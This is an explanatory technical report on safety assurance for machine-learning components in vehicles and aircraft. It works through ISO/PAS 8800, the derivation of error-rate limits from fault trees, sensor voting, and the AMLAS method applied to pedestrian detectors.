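This reason is convincing against a universal number, but not against numbers for particular functions. UN Regulation No. 152, for instance, sets pass/fail tests for automatic emergency brakes in cars. A developer who writes a project-specific argument also still has the difficult task of finding the right number. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates and other targets for the component. According to the paper, this has not been done for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under some conditions and the driver takes over on request.

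**Evidence does not link a given measure or threshold to a level of safety.** For example, two detectors could both meet Hawkins's requirement to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames but differ in safety. At 50 km/h and 20 frames a second, a car records about 115 frames over the last 80 metres before a sign. One detector might miss a random 5% of each sign's frames and still give the car plenty of chances to stop. The other might detect 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never detect the twentieth, so the car would drive through one stop sign in 20.

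An experiment by Skoglund and colleagues shows that the size of an input error can be a poor guide to its effect on a model's output. They tested a network that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery from voltage, current and temperature. In each run they forced one bit of an input to stay at 0 or 1, as a hardware fault might, and compared the resulting estimates with the originals. Forcing bits to 0 changed the temperature data the most, but the errors in the estimated charge were smallest for temperature and largest for voltage. A rule that limited the size of input errors would therefore have flagged temperature rather than voltage.

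A count of safety-related failures on a representative sample, though, supports a limit on the failure rate without a proxy. The lack of evidence is more serious for development measures such as adding synthetic images, because nobody can state in advance how many failures a given amount will prevent. It also affects the developer's own argument. If experts do not know what level of safety a precision of 0.90 corresponds to, a developer who chooses 0.90 doesn't know either until the whole system has been tested. Burton and Herd therefore list target values for common metrics among the open research questions.

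Training methods change so quickly that a table of approved ones could be out of date before ISO had agreed on it. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, expect the interval between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, write that fine-tuning a model changes its weights and so makes earlier validation obsolete.

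Principles also go out of date. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles and finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete for them. One gap is value alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its users intend), which the specification covers in only a few short sections. Rapid change is a good reason not to prescribe methods, but a weaker reason to leave out limits on results. A limit such as "miss no more than one stop sign in 1,000" would still be meaningful if a different kind of network replaced today's.

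**Integrity-level tables do not transfer well to machine learning.** ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A to D by the risk involved, and its tables recommend development methods for each level. For level D code, it highly recommends a coverage measure that checks whether tests have exercised every condition in the program's decisions. A typical image network performs the same sequence of multiplications on every picture, so a single image can exercise nearly all of that code. Coverage would therefore be high even if the network had not learned to recognise a sign in the rain.

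Other parts of ISO 26262 transfer better. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive tests with methods from that standard, including boundary value analysis and experience-based guesses at likely errors. According to the introduction of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262 alone is sufficient for some AI technology. Developers can also assign a requirement to a component where the tables still apply. In the battery example, Skoglund and colleagues add a simple conventional monitor that can block the network's estimate if voltage and temperature indicate a danger of overheating. The monitor can meet a high integrity level by ordinary methods. However, it relieves the network of all safety requirements only if it can intervene in every kind of failure, and the experiments did not test the monitor.

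Together, the four reasons justify leaving most thresholds and methods open in a document that covers all functions and all types of AI. Detailed rules may still be possible for a single, well-understood function.

### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules are easier to audit. An auditor can count whether a system was tested on 1,497 images with no misses, but if the standard only requires sufficient evidence, the auditor has to assess a long argument written by the people who know the system best and have the most to gain from its approval. Small companies may also find it cheaper to follow a list than to develop an argument from principles, and rivals who all follow the same list cannot compete by arguing for a lower standard.

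A more serious objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The best-known example is the case of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Two years earlier, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft that missed serious design flaws that had existed for decades. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flight. When BAE Systems presented its results, about 40% of the hazards were still "open" and about 30% were "unclassified".

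In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made the more general point that engineers who have to argue that a system is safe tend to find reasons why it is. She recommends that they try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other approaches to regulation.

Learned components make this bias easier to act on, because the developer makes so many of the choices. Suppose a team tests a detector on ten independent metrics, and an unsafe version has a 10% chance of passing each one by luck. The chance that it passes at least one is 65%. If the team can choose afterwards which metric represents safety, it can build a respectable argument on one that the detector passed.

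Neither criticism shows that fixed rules would do better. A team can also complete a checklist without thinking, and a rule that required only an entry for each hazard would not have protected the Nimrod's crew. Haddon-Cave's review recommends making safety cases short, easy to understand and "home-grown" rather than abolishing them. Home-grown means that the organisation responsible for the aircraft should write them instead of handing the task to consultants. Fixed rules are most useful for choices that are prone to bias. For example, a standard can require a developer to state the metrics and thresholds before the test, without prescribing them.

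### Independent assessment and its limits

The usual remedy for confirmation bias is to have someone other than its author examine the argument. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority to release the product. People outside the development team can also produce evidence, as in Hawkins, where they create the verification images.

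An independent assessor is good at finding errors of reasoning. A careful outsider could notice the reversed condition in Hawkins's example without knowing anything about neural networks. Omitted hazards are harder to find. So are thresholds that sound reasonable but have no basis, because the assessor has no accepted values to compare them with. Two competent assessors might disagree about whether a precision of 0.90 is enough, and ISO/PAS 8800 would not settle the disagreement.

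The assessor could also repeat the test with new images, but checking a limit as strict as the 0.2% in the earlier stop-sign example would require images of well over a thousand signs, collected across all the weather and lighting conditions of the operating domain. An assessor will usually have to rely on the developer's data. Even the developer may lack information. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* points out that a car maker may have no access to the internal workings of a language model it buys from another company.

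Formal independence does not guarantee a thorough assessment either. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case, and Haddon-Cave concluded that QinetiQ had failed to do its job properly. An assessor who is paid by the developer and hopes for another contract has a reason to be less thorough. Assessment does most to reduce the risk of a biased argument when the assessor has access to raw data, enough time, and an employer who does not depend on the result.

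### Three related documents

UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, also leaves the argument to the developer. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment, but sets no pass/fail values for performance on the road. It mainly adds long lists of topics that the developer must consider in the safety case. These lists make it harder to overlook a hazard and give an auditor specific items to check. The third edition appeared in March 2023.

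VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a series on autonomous systems in all industries. The German electrical engineering association VDE began publishing it in 2021 as an application rule, not a full standard. The series treats failures due to uncertainty as a separate class, alongside random hardware failures and systematic failures, and it includes an assurance case for the system's trustworthiness.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 concerns functional safety and AI in general. It builds on an earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which classifies AI by its role in a safety function and by how well existing standards apply to it. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts concepts from that report to vehicles but does not use its classes. ISO and IEC planned TS 22440 in three parts, for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the third, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, as a new project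 on 6 May 2024.

### The revision of ISO/PAS 8800

ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. ISO had proposed splitting it into two parts, both also publicly available specifications, but has since abandoned both proposals. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which was to contain general requirements, reached stage 00.98 (proposal abandoned) on 16 March 2026.

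The work continues as a full International Standard. By 3 March, about two weeks before it dropped the proposed Part 2, ISO had a preliminary entry for a standard numbered 8800-1. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, for definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, for general requirements. The dates suggest that ISO gave up the document type but kept the plan for two parts. Until the new standard appears, the 2024 edition remains the published text.

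The new Part 2 will contain requirements for any AI technology and any application. Its scope also provides for later parts with more detailed requirements for specific methods, such as machine learning, and examples of applications. DIN's project *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, which began on 2 June 2026, will apply the existing specification to particular vehicle functions. Both could give developers more of the detail that ISO considered impossible to provide in a single document for every kind of AI.

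## Aircraft emergency braking: from a system target to a component requirement

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk of a vehicle into error rates for its components. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a similar gap in aviation and works through one way to close it.

Aviation engineers set an upper limit on the average probability of each hazard, called a quantitative safety objective. The limit is lower for hazards that could cause worse harm. Engineers traditionally divide this limit among only the hardware parts of a system. Software gets a development assurance level instead, which determines how rigorously a team has to develop it. Pai, who works at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects regulators to require numerical limits for learned components too. Current guidance does not explain how to derive a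 performance requirement from such a limit, which metrics to use, or what values are acceptable.

### The system and its target

The example system helps keep taxiing aircraft out of prohibited areas. A neural network looks for "no entry" signs in images from a forward-facing camera, and a controller warns the crew when the aircraft gets close to one. The system can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning. Pilots remain the main safeguard because they watch for the signs themselves, so a faulty warning is a "minor" hazard, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

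Pai divides this limit using a corrected version of a fault tree from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues. A fault tree is a diagram that traces a system failure back to the component failures that can cause it. Here, a warning can fail to appear because of the cockpit warning system, the controller or the sign detector. The share for missed signs is 4 in 10,000 per flight, a tenth of what the overall limit allows over an average flight of four hours. An aircraft passes two of these signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai states the result per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if the result applies to each sign.

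One correction is to count failures where the detector misses a sign while every part of the system is on and working. The learned component's limit has to cover these failures. The older tree treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, as if the system had shut down.

### From the target to a miss rate per image

Software after the network takes 12 images at a time and confirms a sign if the network found it in at least six, so the network does not have to find the sign in every image. The number 12 depends on how long the aircraft takes to stop. At a top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. If detection begins 85 metres from the sign, that leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for detection, which is enough for 12 images at about ten a second.

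The safety-related failure is that the software does not confirm a sign that is there, which happens when the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. Any output other than a correct detection, with the right label and position, counts as a miss. If the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), summed from i = 7 to 12,

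where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the misses. At p = 10%, P is 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the limit. It reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at about p = 12.4%. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin. The metric follows from the formula, because p is the false negative rate, the share of images of signs in which the network fails to find the sign. An equivalent requirement is a recall of at least 90%, since recall is the share that it does find.

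Other confirmation rules give other limits. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that the network reports a sign in 5% of images that contain none.

| Detections needed in 12 images | Highest acceptable miss rate per image | Chance of confirming a sign that is not there |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.2% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 6 | 12.4% | 1 in 90,000 |
| 7 | 8.3% | 1 in 2 million |

Pai reads a range of 8.7% to 17.7% off a graph, and both figures are slightly too lax. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%, using a different probability distribution. With those values, Pai's formula gives a failure probability of 4 in 10,000, which is twice the limit.

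As the last column shows, a rule that tolerates more misses also lets through more false alarms. Pai considers only approaches to real signs, and concedes that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. A developer who has to limit both kinds of error cannot choose the confirmation rule from the miss rate alone.

One of Pai's further requirements is hard to justify. It caps the share of misses in a group of 12 at 18.7%, which is the expected share plus one standard deviation, so three misses exceed the cap. A network that misses exactly 10% of images would exceed it in 11% of groups, although the system can tolerate six misses in a group.

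Pai also estimates how many test images the developer needs. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent samples from any distribution, limits the chance that a measured error rate is far from the true one. To keep the difference within 1.2 percentage points, half the margin between 10% and 12.4%, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, the developer needs

ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393 images.

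Pai notes that this figure is cautious. By a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, about 1,800 independent images with a measured miss rate of 10% would be enough to show, at 99.9% confidence, that the true rate is below 12.4%.

### When the images are not independent

The 12 images come from one camera in little more than a second, so whatever hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. Suppose the network misses the sign in 2% of images in good light and 30% at dusk, and one approach in ten takes place at dusk. The average miss rate is 4.8%, less than half the rate the requirement allows. But at dusk, the chance of seven or more misses in 12 is 3.9%. Across all approaches, the system would fail to confirm about 39 signs in 10,000, which is 19 times the limit.

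Pai accepts that the images are not independent but argues that assuming independence serves only to define the requirements, which the developer must then verify with realistic image sequences. A network that meets all the requirements would meet the system's target, because the first requirement is the limit of 2 in 10,000 itself. Meeting the per-image limit alone is not enough, as the dusk example shows, so a developer has to test whole approaches as well as single images. To support the limit of 2 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the test needs 14,978 independent approaches to signs with no failure to confirm.

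The calculation also depends on how often each condition occurs. If the airline in the example moved its aircraft to an airport where half of all approaches were at dusk, the average miss rate would rise to 16% without any change to the network. Pai proposes describing the operating domain carefully, including the frequency of each kind of input, and considering how long those frequencies will stay the same.

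### Fault trees and the frequency of inputs

Dong, Huang and colleagues also use fault trees in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), but their method starts earlier, with the search for hazards. A team of experts examines each item of data that passes between parts of the system and asks what would happen if it were wrong, late or missing. For example, if an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables misclassifies an object, it could navigate erratically and then collide with something. The team links such events into chains from cause to consequence, which become the branches of a fault tree.

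An invented example shows how the tree divides a limit. Suppose the vehicle may come too close to a pipeline on at most 1 mission in 10,000, and thruster faults account for 0.2 in 10,000. That leaves 0.8 in 10,000 for missions on which the classifier makes a dangerous error and the sonar alarm also fails. If the alarm fails one time in 100, the classifier may make such an error on 0.8% of missions, because 0.8% × 1% = 0.8 in 10,000. If the alarm fails one time in ten, the classifier's limit drops to 0.08%. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different values until the team finds a combination it can achieve in practice, then retraining the network until it meets its share. The developer still has to convert the limit per mission into a limit per image, as Pai's formula does for the braking system.

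Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the classifier and the alarm fail independently. A thin cable that neither the camera nor the sonar picks up would make both fail at once, so the tree would need a separate branch for that case.

Dong and colleagues pay more attention than Pai to estimating the component's failure probability. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the probability of an error in each one, and weight it by how often inputs from that cell occur in operation:

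λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability of an error there. In an artificial dataset with 62,500 cells, the plain average of the error probabilities was 0.30%, but the weighted estimate was 0.49%, because the errors were concentrated where inputs were common.

Two of the estimate's several assumptions are especially doubtful. First, the available data have to reflect how often each kind of input occurs. Dong and colleagues admit that the data may not do so, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the network also learns the rare classes. Second, in the many cells that contain no data, the method assumes that the network's most frequent answer is correct. A network that is wrong throughout such a cell would get a perfect score there. This may be one reason the weighted estimate for the artificial dataset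 is so far below the 1.8% error rate in an ordinary test.

The underwater vehicle's fault tree also lacks a numerical safety target at the top. Dong and colleagues suggest making the vehicle at least as safe as human divers or remote operators, but they found too little data on how safely people do this work. A fault tree can divide a target among components, but setting the target requires a separate judgement about acceptable risk.

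### Why system testing alone is not enough

A developer could avoid all these assumptions by testing the complete system and counting its failures. This is practical when the limit is as lenient as that of the airport warning, but much less so for serious accidents. If collisions happen at random, once every M kilometres on average, the chance of driving N kilometres without one is e^(−N/M). To show at 95% confidence that the average distance is at least M, a team has to drive far enough to bring this chance down to 5%, which gives

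N = M · ln(20) ≈ 3.0 M.

Showing a mean of 3.85 million km between collisions therefore takes just under 11.6 million km without a collision. A single collision raises the required distance to about 18.3 million km. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the required distance with no collisions is about 35 million km.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 50 km/h would cover 11.6 million km in about three months. A large company could do that once but could hardly repeat it after every significant software change. The test would also come at the end of development, when a failure is most expensive to correct.

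Deaths are much rarer than collisions. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimate that drivers in Germany covered at least 250 million km for each fatal accident they caused in 2019. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car matches that record would take about 750 million km without a fatal accident. For a test of the perception software on recorded images, they assume that the public will want automated cars to be at least ten times safer than human drivers. Their most favourable estimate is that this test would need 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output that year.

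A fleet in service can eventually cover such distances. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is many times the 11.6 million km in the collision example but short of 750 million km. Data collected in service also comes too late to justify the first release, and Waymo describes its data as a retrospective check on a safety judgement that it makes by other means.

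Test driving can contribute more when a team already has good reasons to trust the car. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list about system safety, recommends asking how much driving adds to developers' existing confidence. Suppose a team is 90% sure that its car averages 38.5 million km between collisions, and believes the average is otherwise 1 million km. After 3 million km without a collision, the team can be 99.4% sure of the higher figure. This result depends on the initial 90%, which has to come from evidence about the design and its components.

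### Two-out-of-three voting at BMW

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW combined such evidence for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives the car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The framework starts from a limit on injuries and divides it among hazardous situations. In one example, a stationary vehicle partly blocks the lane. This happens once in 50 hours of driving, a collision is certain if the car does not react, and 10% of these collisions are fatal. If the situation may cause at most one death in a billion hours, the highest acceptable probability p of failing to react follows from

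0.02 per hour × p × 1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁹ per hour,

so p is 5 in 10 million. The paper estimates that demonstrating this directly would take about 2 million successful trials, and at 95% confidence it would take 6 million.

For redundancy, BMW uses a camera, a radar and a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), each of which detects obstacles. The car brakes if at least two of them trigger a braking signal, so one faulty sensor can't prevent braking or cause it.

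A second example shows how voting reduces the data needed. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. The paper estimates each sensor's failure probability as the number of misses plus one, divided by the number of encounters plus two, which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

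p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 in 100,000.

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 91,000 encounters without a failure. The paper rounds this to 100,000 and concludes that voting cuts the required data by a factor of 100. The reduction grows as the target gets stricter. For the blocked lane, three equally good sensors would each need a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000. By the same rule, that takes about 2,450 trials without a miss, about 800 times fewer than 2 million.

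These figures come from simplified examples, and the paper warns that their numbers favor clarity over realism. The 1.1 in 100,000 is also an average estimate, not an upper bound. With a 95% bound for each sensor, the formula gives 6.3 in 100,000, nearly six times as much.

The most important assumption is again independence. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, spray from a lorry hides a pedestrian from two sensors at once. This alone would make the system's failure probability about nine times the paper's estimate, and a test with 1,000 encounters would have less than a 10% chance of including such a case. If two sensors each miss 0.2% of pedestrians independently, both will miss the same pedestrian in 4 cases per million. Even a correlation of 0.01 between their errors would raise that to 24 per million.

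Gottschalk and colleagues measured much stronger correlations between the errors of neural networks that classified small images. The correlation was close to 0.60 even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting values. Special training reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, though not well enough to achieve the saving that independence would allow. Radar and cameras differ more than two views of a digit do, so their errors may be less correlated, but a developer has to show this for the actual sensors.

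BMW's framework includes measures against shared failures. In the blocked-lane example, developers train the three channels on independently collected datasets, and in extreme weather the system hands control to the driver or stops safely. The paper calls its use of independence a "first analysis" and includes a later step for studying dependence. Berk et al. (2017) had already proposed a statistical method for planning test drives that accounts for dependent sensor errors.

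It is hard to get enough data on the dependence. Engineers usually don't know how much the conditions that make different subsystems fail overlap, or how often those conditions arise (Strigini, 2021). Showing directly, at 95% confidence, that two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian in fewer than 1.1 in 100,000 encounters would take about 270,000 encounters without a joint miss. A developer who wants to keep the hundredfold saving therefore has to argue for independence largely from the physics of the sensors and from tests in conditions that could make several of them fail at once, such as heavy spray.

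## Object detection for road vehicles: the parts of the argument and its weak points

A fault tree or a braking calculation can give a developer a limit for the learned component, such as a maximum miss rate per image. The developer then has to argue that the component stays within that limit. AMLAS, the University of York's method, offers a template for the whole argument. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revised it and illustrated it with the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also uses in BSI's example. That detector is hypothetical, so two pedestrian detectors that researchers built are a better test of the method.

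### Six stages and their claims

Each stage of AMLAS requires artefacts such as documents and datasets, and ends with a pattern, which is a GSN diagram with ready-made claims and placeholders. The developer fills in the placeholders, for example replacing "{ML component}" with "the pedestrian detector", and attaches the artefacts as context or evidence. The 2021 version has 34 artefacts.

| Stage | Main claim | Artefacts and evidence | Where output uncertainty enters |
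|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements allocated to it in its environment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component | The risk the vehicle can accept, given any backup from other sensors or a driver |
| 2. Safety requirements | The model meets requirements that correctly translate the allocated ones | Performance and robustness requirements; results of expert reviews or simulation | Limits on misses, false alarms and position errors |
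| 3. Data management | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model | Data requirements and their justification; three separate datasets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | Gaps and wrong labels, which can cause errors and also hide them |
| 4. Model learning | The development of the model is sufficient | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The detection threshold, which trades misses against false alarms |
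| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data its developers have not seen | Independent test results, sometimes with formal proofs; a log of the verification strategy | Error rates, including those in difficult conditions |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the vehicle | Integration tests; a log of expected erroneous behaviour (2021) or of deployment assumptions (2025) | Monitoring in operation, and the vehicle's response to likely errors |

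The top claim rests on a development branch and a deployment branch. The development branch leads through the safety requirements to stage 5, where test results support each requirement directly. AMLAS attaches the data and learning arguments to this branch at assurance claim points, which mark steps that need their own supporting argument. Good data and careful training are reasons to trust a model, but they do not show that it meets a limit, so they cannot make up for poor test results.

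The test results also need care, because the error rate on verification data collected under AMLAS does not estimate the failure rate on the road. The people who collect the data look for realistic ways to make the model fail and keep the images from its developers. This is a good way to find faults, but it can make difficult conditions more common in the data than on the road. The earlier detector misses 1% of stop signs in ordinary light and 10% in low sun, so it misses 1.45% on roads where 5% of signs appear in low sun and 3.7% in a verification set where 30% do. A developer who wants a bound on the failure probability needs a second, representative sample or has to weight the results by how often each condition occurs on the road.

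Formal proofs can establish that no small change to the pixels of a given image will alter the model's output. But Hawkins and colleagues caution that a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06 gives users little information about how the model performs in rain.

### One requirement, from the vehicle to the evidence

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) applies a forerunner of AMLAS to a self-driving car in a British town in daylight. It starts with the requirement that the vehicle shall stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. This requirement would apply even if the car used no machine learning.

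The next step is to work out when the car must detect the pedestrian. At 60 km/h on a damp road, comfortable braking slows the car by about 20 km/h each second. Gauerhof and colleagues put the stopping distance at around 50 metres, so at that distance the detector has to identify anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it. Steady braking at that rate would stop the car in 25 metres. The extra 25 metres may be an allowance for reaction time or an arithmetic error, but they make the requirement more cautious. They give the detector 1.5 seconds, or 45 images at the camera's 30 a second, before the car has to brake. Beyond 50 metres, the detector's outputs may be highly uncertain.

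The component that receives the detections ignores changes that last for a single frame, so Gauerhof and colleagues allow the detector to miss a pedestrian in at most one frame in five. It must also place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. The team used these limits to derive requirements on the data, and checked those requirements against JAAD, a public collection of street videos filmed from cars.

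| Level | Requirement | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stop if a pedestrian is crossing | Outside the experiment |
| Detector | Identify pedestrians on or near the crossing from 50 metres | Average miss rate of 29% for pedestrians over 50 pixels tall, and 47% for those between 50 and 75 pixels |
| Detector, by frame | Miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 frame in 5 | No result, because the team had no software to test sequences |
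| Data | Include pedestrians as far away as the car needs to detect them | Not met: most pedestrians are very close to the car |
| Data | Label every pedestrian correctly | Unclear: little information on how anyone checked the labels |

The miss rates allow a rough check of the frame requirement, although they are averages over settings that permit more or fewer false alarms. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a pedestrian in 47% of frames would break the limit in 77% of five-frame sequences, and one that missed 29% would break it in 45%. Even these results may overstate the detector's performance. If a camera's 1,280 pixels span 50 degrees, a person 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres is only about 47 pixels high. The people the requirement is meant to protect would then be too small to be included in the results.

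The dataset also lacks umbrellas, fog and people running, and because its videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, it has no British pelican crossings. Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that a public dataset is not sufficient here. Their requirements turned a general concern about foreign data into a specific list of images to collect, but did not improve the detector.

The labels in a dataset can matter as much as the images. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists settled the labels by discussing their disagreements instead of voting. A developer who measures a miss rate against unchecked labels therefore cannot tell how many of the errors come from the model.

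### A complete case in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied all six stages of AMLAS to their system, SMIRK. They believe this is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than the people who developed it. SMIRK brakes a simulated car when the radar predicts a collision within four seconds and a neural network recognises a pedestrian in the camera image. At the top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, and most of the numerical requirements apply within 80 metres.

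Gauerhof and colleagues allowed at most one missed frame in five, without exception, which no learned component can guarantee. Borg and colleagues relaxed this limit for SMIRK, which has to meet it in 99% of five-frame sequences. A separate requirement caps the miss rate within 50 metres at 7%. If misses are independent, a detector with a 7% miss rate would break the sequence limit 4.2% of the time, over four times the allowance. It would need a miss rate of about 3.3% to comply. A developer who sets several limits on the same failure should check which one is the strictest, because the others add little.

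To validate the requirements, the team held a formal inspection in which reviewers read the document individually and then compared findings. This led to two new requirements, that the network recognise pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. The inspection is useful evidence for stage 2, though the reviewers came from the organisations that wrote the case.

The data came from a simulator with eight human figures. Each figure walks through 616 scenarios that vary its speed, direction and distance, for a total of 4,928. To keep the datasets independent, the team used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three for verification. The only child is among the verification figures, so the training data included no children. This makes the test demanding, but it is still small. The 1,848 verification scenarios reuse the same three figures, so as a test of whether the network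 recognises people who look unfamiliar, they are closer to three trials. Even if the three were a random sample of pedestrians and the network recognised them all, it could still fail to recognise up to 63% of people, at 95% confidence.

SMIRK also has a "safety cage", a second network that checks whether an image resembles the training data. If it does not, the system does not brake. The cage is meant to prevent braking for objects that are not people, which Borg and colleagues consider dangerous because the driver has no chance to counteract it. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian whom the system misses. But because uncertainty stops the system from braking, the cage could also reject a correct detection of a person in a costume or a wheelchair, who may look unlike anything in the training data. The same design would be much harder to defend in a car without an attentive driver. The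 scoping stage therefore has to settle what the car should do when the detector is uncertain, before anyone chooses a threshold.

### Three kinds of assertion

AMLAS provides claims and places to attach evidence, but a developer can fill in every placeholder and still have a bad argument. Burton and Herd attach claim points to the argument's assertions about context, evidence and inference, and look for weak points in those assertions. Their example is a pedestrian detector with a check for unfamiliar inputs, such as SMIRK's cage.

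**Context.** Defining an unfamiliar image requires first defining a familiar one, which takes a fairly complete description of what pedestrians and streets look like. Besides the requirement to detect every obstacle, Burton and Herd suggest restricting the environment or continuing to collect observations after release to improve the description. Borg and colleagues restricted the environment drastically for SMIRK, whose operating domain is a country road in clear weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. This restriction makes a complete case possible, but very few real roads meet these conditions.

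The argument for the British crossing makes a more dangerous assumption, that people cross the road only at the crossing. Gauerhof and colleagues state this openly and do it to keep the scenario simple. If someone steps off the kerb 10 metres past the crossing, the detector could meet every requirement and the car could still hit them. The developer has to extend the requirement to the whole road or show that a fence keeps people from crossing elsewhere, because better test results cannot fix this problem.

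**Evidence.** It is hard to show how well a check for unfamiliar inputs works, because such inputs are rare and their definition is uncertain. Burton and Herd propose dedicated tests, including some with synthetic or altered images. In SMIRK's synthetic tests, the unfamiliar objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders that slid across the road, but a check that rejects a sliding cone might still accept a deer or a picture of a person on the back of a lorry. Borg and colleagues list the weak validity of such negative examples as one of their main lessons. Synthetic images have perfect labels, but the developer still needs some real images to show that the results carry over to the road.

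**Inference.** The measurable properties used as evidence of safety, such as accuracy and robustness to noise, may not reflect the causes of dangerous errors. The proposed repair is for the team to analyse the failures it finds in tests, look for their causes and add requirements that address them. For the check on unfamiliar inputs, the team also needs experiments to measure how often such inputs occur and how often they lead to errors. Suppose the check catches 90% of unfamiliar inputs, but these inputs cause only 10% of missed detections. The check then prevents only 9% of all missed detections, even if the car responds perfectly to every warning.

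More testing does not remove all of these doubts. Burton and Herd rank them on four levels adapted from the economist Sheila Dow. The first two concern chance, and a confidence interval can express them. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the situation well enough to know what evidence to collect. A hundred thousand more images from the same streets would narrow the confidence interval but barely reduce the doubts on the third and fourth levels.

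Burton and Herd therefore think a convincing assurance case may be possible if either the task and environment or the model's behaviour is well understood. If both are highly uncertain, they consider such a case inconceivable with the methods of 2023. A deep network that has to find pedestrians anywhere in a busy city is close to this second situation. They advise starting in a simple environment and lifting the restrictions gradually as observations from operation reduce the uncertainty.

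### What the case has to contain

Clause 8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers context, evidence and evaluation only in general terms. The AMLAS stages and the weaknesses that Burton and Herd identify give a more specific list for an object detector. AMLAS does not require confidence levels or the frequencies of conditions, so these come from the quantitative methods described earlier.

1. The vehicle-level safety requirement, with the risk it accepts and the source of that figure.
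2. The operating domain, including how often each important condition occurs, and every assumption about the vehicle, the driver and other road users.
3. A limit on each safety-related failure, with a confidence level.
4. An argument that a detector within those limits makes the vehicle meet its requirement, including what happens over a sequence of frames.
5. Requirements on the data, and for each dataset a record of the gaps and why they are acceptable.
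6. Evidence that the labels are correct.
7. A log of the choices made in training, including the reason for the detection threshold.
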